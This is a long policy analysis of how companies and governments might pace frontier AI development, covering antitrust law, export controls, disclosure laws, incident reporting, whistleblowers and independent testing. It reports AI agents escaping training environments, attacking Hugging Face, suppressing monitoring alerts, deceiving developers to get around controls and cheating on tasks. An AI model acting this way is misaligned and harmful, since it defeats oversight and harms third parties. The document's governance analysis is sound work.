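OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, and says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". At the end of the month it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

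Meanwhile, the companies kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of the month. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

A company can release a new model without breaking the pledge. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and that progress would "still seem fast". The company may have trained the model before it made the pledge, or the model may be a cheaper one that does not advance the frontier. How fast the best models improve is a better test, and by that measure no slowdown was visible by November. The research group Epoch AI reported that month that Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on an index combining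 many benchmarks, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. But slower training in September might not show up in released models for months.

The pressure to speed up has also grown. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a report suggesting that AI has dramatically accelerated Anthropic's development work, and similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI.

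Anthropic's most specific new commitment to address this acceleration is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on improving later models. Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is at least within the range Amodei says safety research needs. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep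 using the previous model while they waited.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the wait and the training delay. One morning's trading is only weak evidence against the fear that shareholders will punish every delay.

### What American antitrust law allows

Competition law treats an agreement among rivals to supply less as one of the most serious offences, because such agreements usually harm customers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". American courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal per se, which means they condemn them without hearing any justification. Felstead warns that a joint pause could fall into this category,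 because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

A court that did apply the rule of reason might still reject safety as a defence. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any sale. But a company would have to defend itself for years to find out, and would owe three times the damage if it lost.

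The table gives a rough guide to what rivals may do. The entries on pauses follow Felstead's analysis, and the others follow from the general rules.

| Action | Likely position in the United States |
|---|---|
| One firm slows down by its own decision | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Firms jointly ask Congress for rules | Lawful |
| Firms share safety research, test methods or incident reports | Probably lawful if they keep prices and release plans out of it |
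| Firms write common safety standards | Probably lawful if use is voluntary, doubtful if they agree to sell nothing that falls short |
| Each firm hires the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Doubtful, because one firm's failed test halts another's work |
| Firms agree on release dates or limits on training | Probably unlawful |
| Firms obey a law that limits training | Lawful |

The shared capability limits that OpenAI proposed in November would probably count as an agreed limit on training if the companies adopted them privately. Felstead also points out that any pause depends on firm commitments, notices to rivals, checks and penalties, which a plaintiff would also use to prove an illegal agreement.

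In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) reports that four paying subscribers sued on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down, largely in public on 12 September, and that subscribers will get less for their money. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Their case looks weak if it rests mainly on the chief executives' posts, because the Supreme Court held in 2007 that plaintiffs must offer facts that suggest an agreement, and that similar behaviour alone is not enough. The case would be stronger if the companies later adopted matching limits.

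### What an exemption would take

Amodei foresaw the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting. They may have had different things in mind, since the companies can share test results without a waiver but would take a serious risk by agreeing on how fast to develop AI.

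David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to slow down but opposed any antitrust waiver. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, quotes his post telling them to stop pretending that antitrust law must be suspended "so you can form a cartel". He also wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". The companies' lawyers would worry about such an agreement, and Sacks's encouragement would not protect the companies in court.

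Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, was also sceptical. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, he doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions to agree on limits to development. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would support an exemption.

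The FTC and the Justice Department could help without Congress by publishing guidance on which safety agreements they would judge by the rule of reason. They have opened a joint inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. But guidance would not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, such as the four subscribers, from suing. Protection from those lawsuits would require a statute, which would have to specify who may talk, about what and under whose supervision, so that it did not also protect ordinary collusion.

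Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop when their models cross set thresholds. A company that obeys such a law is not conspiring, so the antitrust problem largely disappears. The law would also impose the penalty that a private agreement lacks. In June, however, Felstead considered such a law the least likely solution in the near term.

### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Some critics think the companies want a slowdown because they are ahead. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making the case for concentrating power with Anthropic (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The columnist Erick Erickson argues that an audit costs much the same whatever the size of the company, so a large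 company can absorb the cost easily and a start-up cannot (*Against AI Regulatory Capture*, The Patriot Post, 2026). He says Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the article.

The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down could raise profits even if it made nobody safer. If every leading developer cut its spending on computing for research and future models by a third, Anthropic would save about $3.2 billion in six months at its early 2026 rate of spending. It would not lose ground to the others, but customers would wait longer for better models.

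Defenders of pacing can reply that a limit on capability affects the leader first. Suppose the leading model scores 170 on some test and a challenger's model scores 160. With a ceiling of 175, the leader can gain only 5 points and the challenger can gain 15, so the challenger can catch up. But if the limit is instead on the rate of progress, and no company may improve by more than 10 points a year, the leader can keep its 10-point lead for as long as the limit lasts. Whether pacing protects the leaders therefore depends on its design. Amodei's proposal would limit the rate of progress, so it is open to the objection that it protects the leaders unless the limit applies only to companies at the frontier.

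Erickson also complained that Amodei's essay did not mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic money. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Amodei's second essay, which accepts that companies should stay liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law. That answers part of the charge, but the better test of the companies' motives will be whether they accept limits that make them lose their lead.

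### Why countries fear slowing down alone

Governments face much the same problem as companies, but no court can make them keep an agreement. If the United States slows down and China does not, American companies may lose sales and the American armed forces may face an opponent with better AI. China has the same reasons to fear an American lead.

Amodei accepts that this limits how much democracies can slow down by themselves. If they delay by more than their lead, he writes, Chinese projects will pull ahead. For example, if American companies need 15 more months to reach some dangerous level of capability and Chinese companies need 24, the American companies could delay by 9 months and still reach it at the same time as the Chinese companies.

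Export controls are meant to give American companies more time. These companies design most of the best AI chips, so the US government can restrict what Chinese developers buy. If a shortage of chips slowed the Chinese companies' progress by a third, they would need 36 months instead of 24, and the American companies could delay by 21 months. Amodei supports three bills to tighten chip controls and wants the United States to keep its controls while it negotiates with China.

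The calculation leaves out several effects. Chinese developers learn partly from American models, so an American slowdown would probably slow them too, and the Americans could delay somewhat longer without losing their lead. On the other hand, controls may make the Chinese government less willing to negotiate. A developer that is short of chips may also cut back on safety first, as the race model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predicts for a market with few firms.

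In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that no plausible American lead is long enough to make the risk very small. He thinks that would take many years of slower development, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He proposes that American companies pause their research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

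The disagreement is mainly about how long safety research needs. If it needs a year or two, a United States lead extended by export controls might just be long enough. If it needs a decade, the United States cannot secure enough time unless China also agrees to slow down. Nobody can say with much confidence which is right, so there is reason to start negotiations early, because an agreement would take a long time to reach.

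Anthropic suggested in June that treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles could serve as a loose model for agreements to slow AI development, according to Scientific American. Under the 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's sites. Inspectors could count data centres and chips as they counted missiles, because these are large or hard to make. But it is much harder to see what a data centre is computing, and a finished model is easy to copy onto a few disks. Even an agreement with inspections can fail. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

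### What governments have agreed so far

In September 2026, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it. The hotline does not limit what either country builds, but it could prevent a conflict if a government suffered an attack like the one on Hugging Face and wrongly blamed a rival state.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security goes a little further but includes fewer of the important parties. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States,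 China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that Britain would seek a Manchester Compact on AI during its presidency of the G20 in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, 2026). The compact, which does not yet bind anyone, would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these is a limit on how fast countries may develop AI. Because the G20 includes both the United States and China, Britain could at least put the proposal to the two governments whose agreement matters most.

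## Disclosure laws, incident reports and whistleblowers

A developer that will slow down only if its rivals do too needs to see what they are doing. Customers, investors and prosecutors need similar information before they can punish a careless company. Disclosure laws force developers to provide some of this information. They mostly let companies choose their own safeguards, which probably helped the laws pass where stricter bills had failed.

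### How publishing could change a company's choice

A disclosure law requires a developer to publish its safety practices. Outsiders compare these with the developer's conduct, and customers, investors, employees or prosecutors respond to any gap. A developer that expects this will be more careful from the start, even though the law does not make it pay for harm.

Each link can fail. The published text may be too vague to compare with anything, outsiders may not see what happens inside the company, and people who learn of a breach may do nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a framework is clear enough to check in 60% of cases, that outsiders notice half of the breaches they could check, and that someone responds to 40% of those. A breach then has a 12% chance of drawing a response. If the company loses 100 when someone responds, its expected loss is 12, less than the 25 a firm gains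 by being hasty in the worked example with λ at 0.25. If auditors noticed every checkable breach, the expected loss would rise to 24, still slightly less than the gain. If every framework were also clear enough to check, it would rise to 40.

Customers mainly punish failures that hurt them, and the evidence for disclosure is mixed even when the people reading the disclosures are the ones at risk. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998, and the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hospital admissions for food poisoning then fell by about 20%. Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data in 2019 and attributed the apparent improvement to a salmonella outbreak that had inflated the earlier figures.

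### What the laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It follows the "trust but verify" approach that Bommasani and colleagues recommended to Newsom. Under this approach, companies design and disclose the precautions because they know their systems best, and public bodies check the disclosures. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that the law creates no new liability for harm.

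Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. A catastrophe here means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The company must not mislead the public about these risks or about whether it follows its framework. It can withhold trade secrets and sensitive security details if it explains why.

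New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives companies less time to report incidents. The EU's AI Act covers more models and has much higher fines.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the framework duty applies above $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Developers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties normally starting at 10²⁵ operations |
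| What they must publish | Safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Safety framework | Summary of training data; under the code of practice, summaries of safety documents where needed |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
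| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), it focuses on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, like the other two state laws, and adds independent audits from 2028.

A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train an extremely capable model, and California would not require a safety framework from it because its revenue would be below the threshold. It would still have to report serious incidents.

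The EU's code of practice, completed in July 2025, sets out one way for developers to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the act. Developers that follow the code send their frameworks and full model reports to the European Commission's AI Office, and publish summaries only where these help to assess or reduce risks. This may give the regulator more information than California's officials get, but leave less for a rival deciding whether to slow down.

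Amendments in 2026 postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but not those for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents, test models and fine their developers. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Incidents below the threshold

The attack on Hugging Face happened about seven months after SB 53's reporting rules took effect. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not consider the attack serious enough to meet the law's threshold. According to a complaint the state later filed, about 700 AI agents had attacked the company for roughly two and a half days.

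SB 53 treats a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Property damage counts only on a catastrophic scale. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An attack that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage can therefore go unreported.

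This threshold is too high if the aim is to learn from small accidents before large ones happen. In American aviation, by contrast, pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported this way. An AI developer has more to lose from reporting than a pilot does, because each incident may reveal a weakness to customers, thieves and prosecutors.

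European law goes further in some cases. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the act required developers to report an incident like the Hugging Face attack, but might not require them to report future ones. The act probably doesn't cover models that escape during testing and never go on sale in Europe, because its duties apply to developers that put models on the European market.

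Voluntary disclosure does not fill these gaps. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told state investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). If the two figures are comparable, the public knew about roughly a third of the incidents.

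A deadline also helps little if the developer does not know about an incident. California's 15 days begin when a company discovers an incident, and OpenAI learned of the attack from its victim. A reporting duty may even discourage companies from looking, because a developer that monitors its agents closely finds more incidents and looks worse than one that barely checks. A regulator could counter this by requiring monitoring as well as reporting, and by punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

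*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI opposed the law before its own models escaped and now wants it strengthened. The change may be sincere, but a company facing an investigation also gains from supporting rules that would bind its rivals. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed.

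### What a vague framework allows

It can be hard to tell whether a company has broken its own framework. In February 2026, for example, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of doing so when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. The group argued that the framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

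OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the new model's safety report, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of this ability, so it relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment.

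OpenAI was again judging its own compliance. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the original wording was clear. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said SB 53 requires little more than that a company "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. California's attorney general would not say whether his office was investigating. Disclosure still helped, because without a published framework the watchdog would have had nothing to compare the release against. But the dispute gave other companies a reason to write frameworks that nobody could accuse them of breaking.

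SB 53 does little to counter that incentive. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the state dependent on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update the law's definitions, but FPF's *California's SB 53* explains that in the final version the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague agreement.

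Defenders accept these limits in exchange for flexibility. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that SB 53 can produce evidence for later and better rules. A year after the law passed, the paper still lists basic choices for California to make, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. It also calls on the state to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the state receives enough information about serious incidents.

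California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, must publish an anonymised summary of them each year from January 2027. Because the threshold for reporting is so high, the first summary could be very short even though 2026 was an eventful year.

### Small fines and a large lawsuit

No company is yet known to have paid a fine under SB 53. The maximum fine of $1 million is small for the companies the law covers. OpenAI earns $10 billion a quarter, or about $1 million every 13 minutes.

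Suppose a developer with OpenAI's revenue of $40 billion a year could skip a promised test, release a model a week early and raise that week's sales by a tenth, gaining about $76 million. If it had a one in ten chance of paying California's maximum fine for one violation, the expected cost would be $100,000. The same chance of paying the EU's maximum fine, 3% of annual revenue or $1.2 billion, would have an expected cost of $120 million. Only the European fine could change the decision, unless a court counted hundreds of violations of California's law.

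California's largest action against OpenAI so far uses older laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company over the Hugging Face attack under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits deceptive business practices, and its public nuisance law. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it kept its experiments under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), makes the economic argument about externalities: "The public should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves".

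The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher. In a surgical mesh case, California courts counted each of Johnson & Johnson's misleading communications as a violation and ordered it to pay about $302 million. Bonta is also asking for any profits from the alleged violations and for court orders to change how OpenAI works. Both probably matter more to the company than SB 53's fines.

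OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, and that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta cites some of OpenAI's own disclosures, including one about agents that could suppress monitoring alerts. A prosecutor can hardly ignore such evidence, but other developers may conclude that voluntary disclosure is dangerous, which makes a legal duty to disclose more important.

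### What whistleblowers can and cannot safely report

Employees can notice a gap between a company's promises and its conduct before anyone else, but they have a lot to lose by speaking out. In 2024, for example, OpenAI withdrew terms that had let it threaten departing employees with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company.

SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update anyone who uses it each month and inform its directors every quarter. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

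The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and most engineers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrower coverage to late amendments. Older Californian law partly fills the gap by protecting any employee who reports a suspected breach of law to the authorities or a manager, but much careless conduct in AI development breaks no law. New York's general whistleblower law also covers former employees and many independent contractors, and it protects reports of substantial dangers to public safety.

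SB 53's special protection might not have covered the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring. It applies only to employees whose jobs include managing the risk of critical incidents, and they would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that the danger was catastrophic or that OpenAI was breaking the law. An attack on another company's servers might not qualify. SB 53 also doesn't protect people who take their concerns to the press, although the public learned of these warnings through the press.

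Protection from dismissal is also a weak incentive for someone whose wealth is mostly in the company's shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates investments, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. SB 53 offers no reward, and even 30% of its maximum fine would be $300,000, probably much less than many senior researchers' shares are worth.

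### Safety ratings

Grades can inform the many customers who won't read a company's safety framework. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, assessed eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and safety frameworks. The institute collected public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, and a panel of independent experts gave the grades. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Meta and xAI, received a D or D−. No company received higher than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

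Such an index rewards disclosure, since the panel cannot give much credit for precautions it doesn't know about. The grades also depend on experts' opinions about which precautions matter. The institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so companies can accuse it of having an agenda. However, it publishes its method, so readers can judge the grades for themselves.

Testers can also rate how models behave, for example by checking whether an AI agent cheats on a task when it has the chance. Buyers would probably find such a rating more useful than a framework, because an agent that cheats may return work that only looks finished. But tests of released products show little about how safely a developer handles experimental models, such as those that attacked Hugging Face.

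### The dispute over preemption

State disclosure laws may not last, because Congress can preempt them, meaning override them with a federal law. In 2025 a spending bill included a proposed ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Later that year, supporters of preemption tried to add it to the annual defence bill. Thirty-six state attorneys general opposed the attempt, according to *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025).

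In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal those laws. The White House (2026) then asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Its proposal would stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. It would also stop states from regulating AI development, which the White House considers an interstate activity that affects national security.

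Supporters of preemption argue that companies cannot reasonably follow fifty sets of rules. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls such a patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that state AI laws could also violate the Constitution by excessively burdening trade between states, according to the United States Studies Centre (USSC) in Sydney.

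The argument that state laws create a patchwork of rules is stronger for AI rules in general than for frontier disclosure laws. Only three states have such laws, the main duties fall on a handful of very large companies, and the laws resemble one another. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) adds that all three let developers meet certain state duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards. Congress could therefore create a single standard for those duties without overriding the state laws. If it overrode them without passing equally strong federal rules, developers would have less reason to be careful.

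How much states could still do would depend largely on which laws Congress overrode. The White House has proposed letting them keep enforcing general fraud and consumer protection laws. If Congress followed that proposal, states could lose the power to require safety frameworks but could still sue a company for misleading the public, as California is doing. They would have fewer grounds to sue, though, because they couldn't accuse a developer of breaking promises it never published.

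As of December 2026, Congress has not passed any of these proposals. The most recent is a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, which would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that nobody has formally introduced it. California's legislators opened their new session that month with several stricter AI bills. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that one of them, AB 1, would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". If passed as written, the federal draft could conflict with some of the bills' rules on testing and controlling AI development.

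## Independent testing and the power to block a release

Under a disclosure law, a developer still chooses its own tests and decides whether its model has passed. Mandatory independent testing takes both decisions away from the developer. If the law also lets someone block a model that fails, the developer has to satisfy that person before it can earn anything from the model.

### How a common test changes the race

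In the worked example, a hasty firm saves 10 by skipping care and gains 30 in sales by reaching customers first. Suppose both firms must now submit their systems to a test that takes as long as careful work would. A firm that skips care still saves 10, but it reaches customers no sooner and so gains no extra sales. Taking care is then more profitable when the firm's share of the harm, 60λ, exceeds 10, which happens when λ is above 1/6, compared with 2/3 without the test. The test has this effect even if it never detects a careless firm, because firms can no longer gain sales by rushing.

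A test that catches some careless firms deters carelessness at even lower values of λ. When λ is 0.05, a careless firm that passes saves 10 and pays 3 for harm, leaving it 7 ahead of a careful one. If it fails, it loses 30 in sales to its rival while it does the careful work after all. Being careless is no longer profitable once the test catches about one in five careless systems, whatever the rival does.

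Both results depend on every rival taking the test. If a firm can serve the same customers from a country that doesn't require the test, it keeps its speed advantage, and the tested firms are again under pressure to match it. The length of the test also matters. If the test takes a week and careful work takes three months, a firm can still save most of those three months by skipping the work, unless the test is good enough to detect that.

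### From a new model to a decision

A testing law must first define which models it covers. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending criterion would include well-funded laboratories with nothing to sell, which California law does not require to publish a safety framework.

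Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, would prefer a definition based on whole systems rather than models. According to the trade publication PPC Land, he argues that a model can look unremarkable in isolation but become a potent hacking tool once it is connected to other software. A narrow definition would miss such systems, but too few people are able to test everything a broad one would cover.

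Evaluators need access to more than the public product. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Evaluators may receive versions with weakened safeguards or none, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*. Testing these versions shows what a thief could do with stolen weights. Evaluators also have to attack the version customers will get to learn whether its safeguards work.

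It is hard to decide what counts as failing a test. Anthropic's proposal would let the government act against a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or the automation of AI research. Test results often leave such a risk uncertain, as Anthropic found with its tests of biological knowledge. The decision then depends on who has the burden of proof. The model can go on sale if the government must show that it is dangerous, but not if the developer must show that it is safe.

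The law also has to specify what happens if the testers are late. OpenAI has proposed a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of the plan, points out that CAISI's staffing would then limit how many models the requirement covered. If CAISI could finish twelve evaluations a year and developers submitted twenty models, they could release eight without a completed evaluation. If developers instead had to wait for every evaluation to finish, the government's backlog would delay their releases.

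A developer whose release is blocked needs some way to appeal. American companies can generally ask a court to set aside a federal agency's decision if it is arbitrary or lacks support in the evidence. This helps a drug company, whose patent lasts for years, more than it would help an AI developer, whose model may be out of date before the court rules. An AI developer would probably benefit more from a quick review inside the agency by people who did not make the original decision.

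### Four ways to organise the testing

| Design | Who picks the tester | Who acts on a bad result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary government review | The government, if the developer takes part | The developer | Careless firms can stay away |
| Private auditor | The developer | The developer, unless a law says otherwise | The auditor wants to keep its client |
| Licensed private evaluators | The developer or the regulator, from an approved list | The regulator | Few clients to compete for |
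| Public agency | The government | The agency, by withholding approval | Needs scarce staff and settled standards |

Review is voluntary in the United States. The Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order President Trump signed on 2 June, directed agencies to create a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The test does not cover biological weapons or loss of control, and the order rules out any mandatory licence. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but PPC Land reports that Trump postponed signing it after objections from the industry and from David Sacks.

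A White House official told Semafor that the agencies finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House has no plans to publish it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules". A start-up that was not at the briefing cannot easily tell what joining would involve.

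Leading developers have worked with the government anyway. OpenAI did so before it released GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave the government early access to a model built for cybersecurity. The consultant Craig McDonogh told PPC Land that a voluntary scheme mainly reaches companies that already test thoroughly, while those that test less can decline without consequences. The hasty firm in the worked example could therefore decline and keep its 30.

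*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019) proposes "regulatory markets", which rely on licensed private evaluators. The government sets the results it wants and licenses these private regulators to achieve them. Every developer must hire one. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any that let standards slip. They can also pay higher salaries than a ministry can. In 2026, California's legislature passed SB 813, which would designate qualified organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405, which would set standards for AI auditors. While both bills awaited the governor's decision, OpenAI announced its endorsement of them in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026).

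Competition among evaluators works badly when there are few customers. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If they were all the same size, an evaluator that lost one as a customer would lose a fifth of the market, so it would have a strong reason not to upset any of them. The institute thinks that government testing could be faster and more independent with so few laboratories.

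In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei uses the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as the model for AI regulation, though he would accept either a public agency or licensed private evaluators. An aircraft manufacturer cannot sell a new type of airliner until the FAA has certified its design. The agency can also ground aircraft already in service, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes had killed 346 people. But the FAA had certified the 737 MAX itself, and had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees because they knew the design best. An AI agency would also be tempted to delegate work to the companies it regulates, and it could not draw on decades of accident investigations as the FAA can, although it would have only a few companies to understand.

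### Why an auditor may go easy on its client

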